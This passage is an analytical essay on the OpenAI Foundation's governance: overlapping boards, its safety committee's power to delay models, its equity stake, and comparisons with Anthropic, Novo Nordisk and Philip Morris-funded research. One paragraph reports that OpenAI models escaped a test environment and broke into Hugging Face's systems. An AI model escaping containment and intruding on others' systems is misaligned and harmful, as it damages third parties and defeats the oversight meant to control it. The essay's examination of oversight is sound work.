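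The two programme heads from OpenAI run the programmes closest to the company's business. Zaremba's grants could pay for tests that reveal embarrassing flaws in OpenAI's products, and Makanju's could create future customers for those products. The one programme head from outside OpenAI runs the programme where a good grant is least likely to hurt the company. The foundation's finance chief, Robert Kaiden, also came from outside, but its director of operations, Jeff Arnold, was an early OpenAI employee.

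Former employees can be good choices. Zaremba knows more than almost any professional grantmaker about how AI models fail, and he has publicly urged rival AI developers to test one another's models. Even Not For Private Gain, which doubts that the foundation oversees the company properly, listed his appointment as a sign of progress. Whether he and Makanju still own company shares or expect to return matters more than their past employment, but Taylor's announcement covered neither point.

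### Whose lawyers and staff the board relies on

Renny Hwang, a lawyer for OpenAI's operating company, signed the memorandum on the nonprofit's behalf, even though it committed the nonprofit to keeping control of that company and overseeing its safety decisions. Corporate groups often share lawyers, and the signature doesn't prove that the nonprofit lacked its own advice. OpenAI has said that independent financial advisers helped the board with the restructuring.

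The same problem affects the training that dual directors must take each year, which is meant to make sure they put the mission ahead of private interests. The company's chief compliance officer teaches it together with outside lawyers who specialise in corporate and nonprofit governance. An employee of the company is badly placed to tell directors when they should act against the company. The memorandum doesn't specify who hires the outside lawyers. If the foundation hired its own and put them in charge of the training, the directors would learn about their duties from someone who doesn't need the company's approval.

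The memorandum gives the foundation good terms on staff and resources. The company can't stop supplying free staff and technology without the foundation's written consent, and the foundation's board has the final say in a dispute. But nine of the board's eleven members are also directors of the company, so the foundation could win a dispute only by persuading company directors to decide against the company.

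Borrowed staff also know that their careers depend on the company. The safety committee especially needs its own staff, because its part-time members have to question the work of thousands of full-time employees. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the foundation had anyone dedicated to overseeing the company. In August 2026, the OpenAI Foundation advertised more than 20 jobs and highlighted those in Alzheimer's research, grant operations, recruitment and support for programme heads.

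The foundation could afford to hire safety experts. Paying twenty of them $1 million each would cost $20 million a year, or 2% of the $1 billion that it planned to spend in its first full year of grantmaking. The staffing gap seems to reflect how its leaders see its role. When Taylor testified in the Musk case, he was asked whether the nonprofit had staff dedicated to AI safety research. He described it as a "grantmaking organization" and said that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

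The committee can halt a model, but it relies on OpenAI's employees to learn that something is wrong. A serious incident in 2026 showed why it needs its own sources of information. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". It isn't publicly known whether anyone told the committee at the time. OpenAI later said the committee would oversee its investigation.

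### What the safety committee has done with its power

The best evidence that the foundation sometimes uses its authority is Kolter's testimony in the Musk trial in May 2026. "There were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models," he said. He added that the committee's requests for more information before its final review had led to delays on many other occasions, and that nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority. The jury later sided with Altman, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026), and Musk planned to appeal.

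This testimony shows that the committee does not approve every model on the company's timetable, which rules out the most cynical view. It also suggests that the committee has more influence than the two formal requests alone indicate, since a company that expects hard questions may prepare better answers.

Kolter's account doesn't show that the foundation would make the same decision however much money was at stake. The length, cause and cost of the delays are not public. A week spent waiting for test results might cost the company almost nothing, while a six-month delay during a race with a competitor could cost it billions. The company's lack of resistance could mean that it respects the committee, or that the committee has never asked for anything the company badly wanted to refuse. Kolter was also describing his own committee's work, in a case where OpenAI benefited from showing that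 the nonprofit was really in control.

In September 2026, OpenAI held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, a potentially expensive decision. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* described this as OpenAI's choice. If the committee insisted on it, this is much better evidence of independence than the delays Kolter described. If managers decided by themselves, it is evidence that the company is cautious, and the foundation's willingness to overrule them remains untested.

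The committee is better placed than the full board to make such decisions. Besides Kolter and Christiano, its members include D'Angelo and Nakasone, so foundation-only directors have a much larger share of the seats than they do on the board. But the committee still belongs to a board that dual directors dominate. The foundation must tell California's attorney general before making any material change to the committee's authority, but it doesn't need permission.

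Fan and Nguyen have proposed changing corporate law to require every AI startup to have a board-level safety committee. This would extend such committees to companies that no charity controls. But unless the law also covered who appoints the members, founders and investors could choose people who were unlikely to say no.

### How Anthropic separates the two roles

Anthropic, OpenAI's rival, lets a small group of trustees who hold no shares in the company elect some of its directors. They run its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic described publicly in 2023 and which owns a special class of stock that carries this voting power. The trust was designed to elect one of five directors at first and a majority later, as time passed and the company raised more money. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors. Christiano, one of the first trustees, left in 2024 to join the US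 government.

This avoids the main weakness of OpenAI's arrangement. Trustees can replace a company director without voting on their own seats, and they don't profit when the share price rises. The trust also has no endowment of company stock to protect, because it isn't a grantmaker.

OpenAI's arrangement is stronger in other ways. Its foundation appoints the whole company board, while Anthropic's trust was designed to elect only a majority. The foundation's safety committee can halt a model directly, but Anthropic's trustees would have to act through the directors they elect, which could take too long in an emergency. Anthropic chose the first trustees, and a large enough supermajority of its stockholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. OpenAI's investors can't take away the foundation's Class N rights in this way.

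A foundation could combine the OpenAI foundation's powers to appoint the company's directors and stop a dangerous model with a board like that of Anthropic's trust, where most members don't answer to the company. The restructuring agreements don't prevent OpenAI from doing this. They set a minimum number of directors who serve only on the foundation's board, and the board could exceed that minimum at any time.

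### Do independent directors behave differently?

*Outside Directors and CEO Turnover* (Weisbach, 1988) found that boards dominated by outsiders were more likely than those dominated by insiders to remove the chief executive after poor results. *The Non-Correlation Between Board Independence and Long-Term Firm Performance* (Bhagat and Black, 2002) found no evidence that more independent boards made large US companies perform better. Both papers studied ordinary companies, but Weisbach's result is more relevant to a foundation whose job is to restrain a company when necessary.

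Formal definitions of independence miss many ties, however. *It Pays to Have Friends* (Hwang and Kim, 2009) examined social ties between directors and chief executives at large US companies, such as having attended the same university or served in the same branch of the military. By the usual financial and family tests, 87% of the boards were independent, but only 62% were when social ties also counted. The boards that passed both tests paid their chief executives less and tied the executives' pay and jobs more closely to results.

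The timing of a director's appointment also matters. Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2014), in *Co-opted Boards*, measured the share of directors who joined after the chief executive took office. As that share rose, chief executives earned more and were less likely to lose their jobs over poor performance. The number of independent directors who had joined before the chief executive took office explained more of the difference than the total number of independent directors did.

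By that measure, the OpenAI Foundation does badly. Altman became OpenAI's chief executive in 2019, and D'Angelo is the only other director who joined the board before then. The measure is crude because it groups Kolter and Christiano with directors whose firms buy from OpenAI. It also comes from companies where shareholders wanted more profit, while a foundation may have to insist on less profit. But the result is a reason to doubt that adding one or two foundation-only directors at a time will change much if a board that includes Altman keeps choosing them.

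## Can a foundation be independent when its wealth is the company's stock?

If the OpenAI Foundation replaced all nine of its dual directors with people who had no ties to the company, its largest conflict of interest would remain, because its wealth would still rise and fall with OpenAI's share price. The new directors wouldn't get richer when the price went up, but they would have more to give away. This conflict can be harder to resist than a personal one, because protecting a charity's money feels like a duty.

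### What the foundation owns

At the end of 2025, the OpenAI Foundation held about $140.2 billion of OpenAI shares and $26.8 billion of rights to further shares, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights*. During the Musk trial in May 2026, OpenAI valued the foundation's stake at about $200 billion, up from $130 billion in October 2025, according to the Miami Herald's *Musk's lawyer pushes OpenAI's Brockman to give back $29 billion*.

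The rights to further shares seem to consist mainly of the warrant the foundation received in the restructuring. OpenAI describes the warrant as a right to buy shares at a set price, and says it becomes valuable if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. The further the price is above that level when the warrant expires, the more shares the foundation receives. A tenfold rise over 15 years is almost 17% a year. When Not For Private Gain reviewed the deal, OpenAI hadn't disclosed how many shares were involved, so outsiders couldn't calculate the payout.

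Not For Private Gain argued that the warrant gives the foundation a reason to favour speed even when caution might serve the public better, and that this could bias the safety committee. The group described the target as a tenfold rise within 15 years, which would reward reaching it early. OpenAI's description counts only the price at the end of that period. The company would then have more than a decade to recover from a six-month delay in 2027, while a disaster caused by rushing could make the warrant worthless. The argument about speed is therefore strongest if a short delay would let a competitor take the market permanently.

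The warrant's effect on risk is more worrying. Suppose a cautious strategy would certainly make the shares worth eight times as much by 2040. A reckless strategy has an even chance of making them worth 14 times as much or leaving them where they started. An ordinary shareholder should prefer caution, because the reckless strategy makes the shares worth only 7.5 times as much on average. But the warrant pays nothing under the cautious strategy and has a 50% chance of paying out under the reckless one.

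The foundation's ordinary shares create the opposite incentive, and at the end of 2025 they were worth five times as much as the warrant. The warrant would matter more if the price came close to the target. If the company agreed, the foundation could remove the warrant's incentive by exchanging it for ordinary shares of equal value. It would keep a claim on the company's growth without the all-or-nothing target, and it would lose no control.

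### How the share price could affect a decision

Based on figures for the end of 2025, a 1% fall in the share price would reduce the value of the foundation's shares by about $1.4 billion. The warrant would also lose value. A right to buy shares at a price far above today's normally loses a larger percentage of its value than the shares do, so the total loss would probably be at least $1.7 billion.

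Suppose the safety committee expects that delaying a model by six months would lower the company's value by 5%. The foundation would lose about $7 billion on its shares, roughly seven times the $1 billion in grants it planned for its first full year. The restructuring agreements require the company's directors to ignore such losses in safety decisions. Delaware's attorney general wanted the safety mission to have primacy, "not to be diluted by the pecuniary interests of the PBC", according to Delaware News (2025). Directors will still know how much money is at stake, even if a rule forbids them to give it as a reason.

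Grants don't have even that protection. If a $2 million study of chatbots and teenagers lowered the company's value by 0.1%, the foundation would lose $140 million, or 70 times what the study cost. A grant that won the company new customers could raise the value of the endowment by more than the grant cost. The foundation's staff can tell which kind of grant is better for the endowment without doing these calculations.

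However, these are losses on paper, and they needn't affect the foundation's work because it spends so little of its wealth. A $1 billion budget is half a percent of a $200 billion stake. The foundation has also promised to spend $25 billion on health and AI resilience, with no published deadline. Its stake could lose seven-eighths of its value and still cover that promise, leaving aside the difficulty of selling so many shares. If a director delayed a dangerous model and the share price fell 5% as a result, the foundation wouldn't have to cancel any grants.

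So critics who want the foundation to spend faster should also want it to diversify. If it planned to give away 5% of its wealth every year, it would have to cut its grants whenever the share price fell, and its staff would have more reason than they do now to worry about how the company is doing.

### The case for keeping the shares

Taylor's argument that the company's success pays for philanthropy has held up so far. The foundation's stake gained about $70 billion between October 2025 and May 2026. If the foundation had sold the whole stake in October to diversify and earned 4% over those seven months, it would have gained about $5 billion. The difference, around $65 billion, is more than most large foundations will ever spend.

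There is also a good argument that the shares provide money when the foundation most needs it. If AI puts millions of people out of work, OpenAI will probably be very valuable, and its foundation could use that wealth to help them. The economist Brigitte Roth Tran showed more generally in *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?* that a charity can sometimes do more good by investing in the companies whose harms it fights. A foundation that expects to own its shares for decades also has a financial reason to prevent accidents that would ruin the company.

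The restructuring also gave the foundation a fairer share of the gains if OpenAI is only moderately successful. Luciano-Adams (2026), in *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*, reported evidence from David Schizer, Musk's expert witness, that investors and the nonprofit previously had target payments totaling $275 billion. The nonprofit's target was $6.08 billion, or about 2%, while Microsoft's was $92 billion. The nonprofit would also have received whatever was left over, but the investors' targets were due to grow by 20% a year from 2025, so it would have become very rich only if OpenAI had been an extraordinary success. With ordinary shares, it benefits from any rise in the company's value, though it also loses from any fall.

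Taylor's argument is much weaker as a guide to decisions, because it includes the company's earnings for the charity but leaves out the harm the company might do to everyone else. If a product made the foundation $1 billion richer and did $3 billion of harm to the public, a charity meant to benefit humanity should oppose it. Extra money also does less good once a foundation has more than it can spend well, and the OpenAI Foundation seems to have reached that point for now.

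The hedging argument fails if one of OpenAI's models causes a catastrophe, because the need for AI safety grants would rise sharply just as the shares collapsed. A burst AI bubble would also shrink the foundation's wealth. Eyes on OpenAI plans to press the foundation to diversify for that reason, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy.

Altman has said that OpenAI's mission would take priority if it ever conflicted with investors' returns, according to *Sam Altman says OpenAI will put its mission before its share price* (Dina, 2026). Asked what would happen if the shares fell after a stock-market listing because OpenAI missed its profit targets, he replied, "Then it falls. Maybe it falls a lot, I don't know." That is the right answer, but it's easier to give before the shares have a daily public price. Altman also owns no OpenAI shares directly, while the foundation he helps govern could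 lose $100 billion if the price halved.

### How California's health insurers gave up their shares

California dealt with a similar problem in the 1990s, when nonprofit health insurers wanted to become for-profit companies. Blue Cross of California moved most of its business into a for-profit subsidiary, WellPoint, and sold about a fifth of it to investors in 1993. For the next three years, the nonprofit Blue Cross controlled WellPoint alongside outside shareholders, much as the OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI now.

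That arrangement ended in 1996. Blue Cross gave more than $3 billion in stock to two foundations, according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California*. The two, the California Endowment and the California Health Care Foundation, each had a board separate from the insurer's. The California Health Care Foundation took charge of the WellPoint shares, sold them in stages over several years and passed most of the proceeds to the California Endowment. In the meantime, a voting trust, which holds shares and votes them under agreed rules, limited the California Health Care Foundation's influence over the insurer.

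The two foundations weren't yet independent when they opened. Until the shares were sold, they had much the same institutional conflict as the OpenAI Foundation, since a health policy that hurt WellPoint would also have hurt them. But each sale reduced the conflict, and everyone knew it would end.

Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation, a member of the Eyes on OpenAI coalition, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that these deals established that a nonprofit's assets belong to the public and need independent governance. The coalition wanted the attorneys general to make OpenAI likewise transfer its assets to an independent nonprofit.

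The California deals worked very well for grantmaking, but copying them in full would end the OpenAI Foundation's power over the company. Losing this power mattered less with health insurers, because state regulators already supervised them and the new foundations could improve people's health without running an insurer. The OpenAI Foundation's power to stop a dangerous AI model may be worth more to the public than its grants.

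### How the Novo Nordisk Foundation keeps control

Industrial foundations are charities or similar bodies that own and control a business permanently. They are common in Denmark, where the Novo Nordisk Foundation is the largest. It owns a holding company, Novo Holdings, which owns about 28% of the shares in the drug maker Novo Nordisk. Some of those shares carry extra votes, so Novo Holdings has about 77% of the votes.

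The holding company has its own board and professional investors. It collects dividends from Novo Nordisk, manages a large portfolio of other investments and passes money up to the foundation for grants. The foundation's grant staff therefore don't have to decide when to sell shares, and the foundation doesn't get all its income from one company. This helped when Novo Nordisk's shares lost more than half their value between mid-2024 and the end of 2025.

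The Novo Nordisk Foundation's board is not fully independent of Novo Nordisk. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported in January 2026 that OpenAI's critics had contrasted OpenAI with the foundation, which they credited with "a fully independent board". But the foundation's chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, was Novo Nordisk's chief executive until 2016, and in November 2025 he also became chair of the company's board. Employees of the Novo companies elect some of the foundation's directors. Mads Krogsgaard Thomsen, the foundation's chief executive since 2021, used to run research at Novo Nordisk. The foundation's and company's boards still overlap much less than OpenAI's do.

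Sørensen took over after the foundation and the company's board disagreed about how quickly to replace directors, and the company's chair and six other directors left. This shows that an industrial foundation can use its votes to change a company's leadership, which the OpenAI Foundation hasn't done since the restructuring. But the Novo Nordisk Foundation stepped in to improve the business when the company was losing ground to a competitor, not to give up profit for the public's sake.

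This is partly because the Novo Nordisk Foundation's legal purposes include providing a stable basis for the Novo companies, as well as supporting science and humanitarian causes. Danish law lets it value the business for its own sake, whereas the OpenAI Foundation may value the company only as a means to its mission.

Most research on industrial foundations is about how well their companies perform. In *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership* (2013), Henry Hansmann and Steen Thomsen studied 113 Danish companies owned by foundations. The companies performed better when their foundations kept more distance from management, for example through separate boards. This is only a correlation, and successful companies may find it easier to keep their owners at a distance. Still, it casts some doubt on OpenAI's claim that overlapping boards are needed to avoid "fragmented governance". In *Industrial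 Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018), Thomsen and other colleagues found that foundation-owned companies tended to survive longer, borrow less and replace their executives less often than other companies.

These findings support Taylor's view that a charity can be a patient and competent owner. They don't show how often such owners accept lower profits to protect the public, which is the behaviour that matters most for OpenAI.

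The Novo Nordisk Foundation isn't especially generous for its size either. In 2024 it awarded about 10 billion Danish kroner (roughly $1.4 billion), or around 1% of its wealth. That is about twice the rate the OpenAI Foundation planned for its first full year, but far below the 5% that American private foundations must pay out.

### What selling would cost in control

A foundation normally loses influence over a company when it sells its shares. The OpenAI Foundation would lose little by selling its ordinary shares, because its power to appoint the company's directors comes from its Class N shares. The California Attorney General's memorandum preserves that power for as long as the foundation holds the Class N shares, however few ordinary shares it has.

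The foundation's ordinary shares matter mainly as a defence if investors try to remove a company director, which takes a two-thirds vote. The table leaves out the warrant and is based on the assumptions that the foundation still owns 26% of the company, that this stake is worth $200 billion and that the buyers can vote the shares they buy.

| Ordinary shares sold | Remaining stake | Loss from a 1% price fall | Share of other owners' votes needed to remove a director | Power to appoint directors |
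|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | $2 billion | 90% | Unchanged |
| One-eighth ($25 billion) | 22.75% | $1.75 billion | 86% | Unchanged |
| Half ($100 billion) | 13% | $1 billion | 77% | Unchanged |
| All ($200 billion) | 0% | Nothing | 67% | Unchanged |

Selling an eighth of the shares seems worthwhile, because it would pay for the whole $25 billion commitment, whatever happened to the company afterwards, and would barely weaken the foundation's defence. The people choosing grants would know that their budgets didn't depend on the share price, though the rest of the endowment still would.

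The foundation may be losing some of this defence without selling anything. Luciano-Adams reported that the company was worth $852 billion in May 2026. A $200 billion stake would be about 23% of that, which suggests that issuing new shares to investors may have diluted the foundation's 26% stake.

The foundation couldn't sell all its stock quickly. OpenAI filed preliminary paperwork for a stock-market listing in June 2026, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI files paperwork opening the door to becoming a publicly traded company* (2026), but Altman has ruled out a listing that year. Private sales are possible in the meantime. *Thrive Capital's first investor letter* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Thrive, one of OpenAI's investors, has been selling part of its stake. But the Thrive fund described in the article was worth only about $3.7 billion, including its investment in SpaceX. The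 foundation's stake is more than 50 times larger, so selling it all would probably require a public market and take several years.

A fixed schedule would be the best way for the foundation to sell its shares. Once the company is listed, the foundation's directors will often know things that other investors don't, such as whether the safety committee is about to delay a model, and selling on that knowledge would be illegal. American securities rules allow insiders to commit to a trading plan in advance, provided they have no such information at the time. Publishing the plan would also stop investors from treating every sale as a sign of trouble. Many small sales would be better than a few large ones, because the committee would have less reason to put off bad news until after the next sale.

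The listing itself could threaten the foundation's control more than selling shares would. Not For Private Gain (2026) asked OpenAI to confirm that the Class N powers and the safety committee's contractual rights would survive the listing. The company can't take away the Class N powers without the foundation's approval, but most of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. A foundation that planned to sell shares would also have a financial reason to accept weaker powers if investors would pay more for the stock as a result.

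### Dividing control from wealth

The foundation could go further and split its two jobs between two charities. The OpenAI Foundation would keep the Class N shares and the safety committee, while a new charity with its own board would receive most of the ordinary shares, sell them gradually and make the grants. This would keep the best part of the California deals without giving up control, as those deals did.

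The charity overseeing the company wouldn't need much money. If it sold $2.5 billion of shares, about 1% of the foundation's stake, and put the proceeds in government bonds paying 4%, it would have $100 million a year for safety experts, lawyers and outside tests. The new charity would still lose money when the safety committee delayed a model, but it would have no vote on the delay.

One drawback is that the overseer could no longer use the ordinary shares to defend a director whom investors wanted to remove, unless the new charity agreed to vote with it. Investors might also dislike being governed by people with nothing to lose. That worry is reasonable at ordinary companies, where people who control a business without owning much of it can use it to enrich themselves. Charity law forbids the overseer's directors to do this, but they could still be careless. The bonds could also make the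 public-support test harder to pass, so the overseer would need donors or another way to keep its tax status.

Giving up the foundation's voting power but keeping its wealth in company stock would be a poor alternative. If the foundation put its Class N shares in an outside trust, the trustees could make safety decisions without an endowment to protect, but the foundation's grants would be as exposed to the share price as they are today.

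The foundation would give up the least control by hiring outside investment managers, because they could handle the ordinary shares while it kept its Class N powers. This wouldn't be enough to make the foundation independent, because the directors would still know that nearly all of its money was in one company. If the directors could also dismiss the managers for selling, the managers might not sell.

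Managers with a firm duty to the foundation alone would be most useful when the foundation's financial interests differ from the other owners'. OpenAI has proposed that several AI companies each give the Trump administration a 5% stake. Not For Private Gain noted in September 2026 that OpenAI hadn't said whether it would contribute new shares or existing ones, which could include the foundation's. If the company issued new shares, all the owners would share the cost, and the foundation's part would be about $10 billion. If all the shares came from the foundation, it would lose more than $40 billion and the other owners would lose nothing. An outside manager would have no reason to agree to that, but nine of the foundation's directors also have a duty to the company, which would benefit.

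## Does company money change what grantees study and say?

If the OpenAI Foundation replaced its OpenAI shares with bonds, its budget would no longer depend on the company, but its grantees would still depend on the foundation. A researcher who hopes for a second grant has a reason to be careful about what they publish, even if nobody asks them to be. The best evidence on whether funding changes research comes from medicine, where company-funded studies favour the funder's product more often than other studies do. Research on technology companies shows that financial ties are common and often hidden, but there is much less evidence that these ties change researchers' conclusions.

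### What happens when drug companies pay

Cochrane, an international organisation that reviews medical evidence, published *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* in 2017. The review covers 75 papers that compared drug and device studies funded by manufacturers with studies that had other funders. It reports the differences as risk ratios. A ratio of 1.27 means that if 50 of every 100 studies with other funders found that a product worked, about 64 of every 100 company-funded studies would.

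| Outcome | Papers | Risk ratio, company-funded against other studies | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results on effectiveness favour the product | 25 | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 |
| Results on harms favour the product | 4 | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 |
| Overall conclusions favour the product | 29 | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 |
| Conclusions agree with the results | 6 | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 |

The figures for harms are too uncertain to support firm conclusions. Cochrane rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for effectiveness and low for overall conclusions.

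Poor technique doesn't explain why the company-funded studies were more favourable, so checking them for the standard flaws would not reveal the reason. They did about as well as the other studies at assigning patients to treatments fairly, keeping track of them and reporting all the outcomes. They did better at blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who is getting which treatment.

Some of the gap may exist because companies tend to pay for expensive trials when early results look promising, so the drugs they test may work more often. But a company can also bias a well-run trial by comparing its drug with a weak competitor. Cochrane's reviewers wrote that sponsorship "leads to" more favourable results, which goes further than their data, because funding was not assigned at random. The choice of promising drugs is a weaker explanation for the last row of the table, because it should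 improve a study's results but shouldn't make the study's conclusions match those results less often.

Newer trials show a similar pattern. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* (Siena et al., 2023) examined 409 trials with at least some industry funding. Results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded only by industry and 80% of those industry funded with others. This is also a correlation, and the gap may arise because companies seek partners for their riskier projects.

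These figures probably overstate how much an AI company's foundation would influence its grantees. Drug makers sell the products being tested and often run the trials themselves. A university that studies Alzheimer's disease with OpenAI Foundation money is in a very different position. The comparison with drug trials is closer if the foundation pays someone to test whether ChatGPT is safe for children.

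### What Coca-Cola's contracts allowed

A funder can also gain influence through the terms of a grant. Between 2015 and 2018, the consumer group U.S. Right to Know sent 129 freedom-of-information requests to public bodies in five countries about their links with Coca-Cola. The 87,013 pages it received included five research agreements between Coca-Cola and universities in the United States and Canada. *Always read the small print* (Steele, Ruskin and colleagues, 2019) compared these agreements with the company's public promises that researchers had full control of their studies and that it couldn't prevent publication.

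The terms varied, but some of them gave Coca-Cola a good deal of power:

- The company could end a study early without giving a reason. For a study of sports drinks at Louisiana State University, it could then demand all the unfinished work.
- It could comment on drafts before researchers submitted them to a journal. Researchers could ignore the comments unless a draft contained the company's confidential information.
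- In the sports-drink study, researchers needed its written approval to publish anything before they delivered their final report, although the contract said that it would not be approving the content.
- At the University of South Carolina, it could delay publication by up to 120 days to file a patent or protect its commercial interests.

No clause let Coca-Cola block a finished paper because it disliked the results, but the company could have prevented a paper from being written by ending the study and recalling the data. Steele and colleagues found no evidence that it had done so. They found a programme that Coca-Cola seemed to have dropped after months of silence, but nothing linked this to unfavourable findings. Coca-Cola told the BMJ (2019) that it had no right to prevent publication and didn't make funding conditional on a study's outcome.

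At least one of the researchers' disclosures was misleading. In a paper from the South Carolina project, the researchers described their Coca-Cola funding as an "unrestricted research grant." But the university official in charge of research compliance had written in an email that the project's studies were not unrestricted, and that several of the university's agreements gave the company "a substantial say" in how researchers did the work. People who read only the paper would have known that Coca-Cola funded the research, but not what influence the company got in return.

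Grantees can sometimes negotiate better terms. John Sievenpiper, a professor at the University of Toronto, objected to a clause that let Coca-Cola approve or reject any communication that mentioned the company. Coca-Cola agreed to replace the clause with a mutual promise to consult in good faith. A junior researcher with no other funding might not have felt able to ask.

Five contracts are a small sample, all predate the company's formal research principles of 2016, and one of the study's authors helps run U.S. Right to Know. Terms like these are also common. In *Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights*, 86% of the protocols for industry-sponsored trials let the sponsor disapprove or at least review publications. The contracts are therefore better evidence of normal commercial practice than of misconduct by Coca-Cola.

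### The Foundation for a Smoke-Free World

The tobacco company Philip Morris International funded research through a foundation. In September 2017 it pledged $80 million a year for 12 years, or $960 million in total, to a new charity, the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World. The charity said its bylaws prevented tobacco companies from influencing how it spent its money. Its first president, Derek Yach, who had helped develop the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty, promised that the industry would have "zero influence" over the foundation's agenda or research.

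The founding documents limited what the foundation could study, so Philip Morris didn't need to interfere with individual grants. Tobacco Tactics' *Foundation for a Smoke-Free World*, from a University of Bath research group that monitors the industry, quotes the main terms. The foundation's purpose was to support research on alternatives to cigarettes and on "tobacco harm reduction", which in practice mostly means moving smokers to products such as e-cigarettes and heated tobacco. Philip Morris sells such products. The company had to keep paying only if the foundation kept this purpose and worked exclusively towards it. Two-thirds of the directors could vote to study cigarette taxes instead, but the foundation would risk losing the rest of the $960 million.

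Van der Eijk, Bero and Malone (2019), in *Philip Morris International-funded 'Foundation for a Smoke-Free World'*, read the foundation's governing documents and found "multiple loopholes", especially on conflicts of interest. They also objected that the company and Yach had privately settled the foundation's purpose and leadership before it existed, which no later policy could undo. The foundation said it followed published criteria for accepting tobacco money, but the criteria's lead author disagreed, according to BMJ's *The Foundation for a Smoke-Free World* (2021).

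The foundation's tax returns show that it spent $6.46 million on research grants and $7.59 million on communications in 2018, according to *The Philip Morris-funded Foundation for a Smoke-Free World*. One year's figures could mislead, because a new charity has to introduce itself, but the foundation still paid one public relations firm just over $2 million in 2020. Tobacco Tactics found that only about one in six of the grantees in the 2019 return seemed to be based at academic institutions. The foundation said it focused on low- and middle-income countries, but only about 8% of its funding from 2020 to 2022 went to organisations there.

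In 2020 the foundation and Philip Morris rewrote their agreement. They changed its description of the foundation from "free from influence" by the company to "free from improper influence", and added that nothing stopped the foundation from exchanging information with its funder.

Legg, Clift and Gilmore (2023), in *Document analysis of the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World's scientific outputs*, compared more than 700 items by or about the foundation, collected over four years, with a list of methods companies have used to influence science. The foundation's work included all seven kinds of "safe" research on the list, such as research that blames smoking on individual choices or presents the industry's products as the solution. One journal published nine papers on the tobacco treaty, all by the foundation's staff or grantees, under two editors with undeclared financial links to the foundation.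 The publisher later attached a warning to all nine.

The journal episode is strong evidence of a conflict of interest because it doesn't depend on how anyone interprets the research. The rest of the analysis is weaker. Two of its authors had helped create the list it used, it had no comparison group of independent foundations, and some e-cigarette research would have matched the list regardless of who funded it. The analysis did not claim that the foundation or its grantees meant to help the industry.

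The boycott of the foundation may have made the research friendlier to Philip Morris. *Heated tobacco products* reports that the deans of 17 public health schools in the United States and Canada refused to work with it. The World Health Organization urged governments to stay away, and the Bangladeshi charity BRAC returned its grant. When sceptical researchers won't apply, a foundation must choose among people who sympathise with its aims. A boycott of the OpenAI Foundation by critics of AI companies could have the same effect.

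Philip Morris cut its payments to $45 million in 2020 and $17.5 million in 2022. In autumn 2023 it ended the agreement with a last payment of $122.5 million. The foundation's new chief executive, Clifford Douglas, had led tobacco control work at the American Cancer Society. Douglas wrote in Planet of the Vapes (2023) that the board had adopted a policy of refusing tobacco industry money and that any doubts about the foundation's independence "can be laid to rest". In May 2024 the foundation renamed itself Global Action to End Smoking.

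Since the separation, Philip Morris can no longer punish the charity by cutting its payments. Most of the remaining money went into corporate bonds, according to Tobacco Tactics' *Global Action to End Smoking*, and the charity still had $115.4 million in assets at the end of 2025. But its bylaws don't forbid new tobacco money. Its conflict-of-interest policy requires people to disclose a stake in a tobacco or nicotine company only if they own at least 5% of it, so they wouldn't have to disclose a 1% stake in a major tobacco company, which could be worth more than $1 billion.

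The watchdog STOP described the renamed charity as "business as usual" in *Analysis of Global Action to End Smoking's Tax Returns* (2025). Corporate Accountability's *Once a front group, always a front group* (2023) argued that cutting ties with Philip Morris "doesn't change its DNA". That argument is unfair if it means that nothing the charity does could count in its favour. A better test is whether the charity now funds work that could hurt Philip Morris. In 2025 it gave a New York hospital group $169,195 for education on quitting smoking, including harm reduction, and it publicised its own legal brief in a Supreme Court case on flavoured e-cigarettes. Both activities fit the purpose that Philip Morris originally paid for, but they are also consistent with a sincere belief that e-cigarettes save lives.

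Tobacco is an extreme case, because cigarettes kill people who use them as intended and an American court found that the companies had conspired to deceive the public. AI has many benefits, and the OpenAI Foundation's mission is broad enough to cover research on the harm that chatbots do. But Philip Morris shaped the research mainly by choosing a purpose that suited it and a president who believed in that purpose, neither of which required dishonesty. The OpenAI Foundation's choice of programmes and programme heads therefore deserves at least as much attention as any rules it adopts later.

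### What researchers have found in technology and AI

Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla made the comparison with tobacco in *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020). According to *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), they found that a large majority of the computer science academics they studied had at some point worked for a big technology company or taken its money. This is evidence that such ties are widespread, but the claim that they work as they did in tobacco research is an analogy that needs its own evidence.

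*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* adds the example of a 2024 article that called for AI policy to follow scientific evidence. Five of the article's 17 authors, including a Meta vice president and co-founders of several AI businesses, had company links that it didn't disclose. Specialists would have recognised some of the names, but a legislator's staff might not have.

The most detailed recent study covers research on social media, where companies such as Google, Meta and Microsoft also pay for academic work. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 articles in leading journals. It counted an article as having a tie if an author had recently worked for one of four technology companies, received its money or written a paper with its employees. Of the 295 articles, 49% had a tie, but only 20% of all the articles disclosed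 one. Of the 227 articles whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie that the journal's rules covered.

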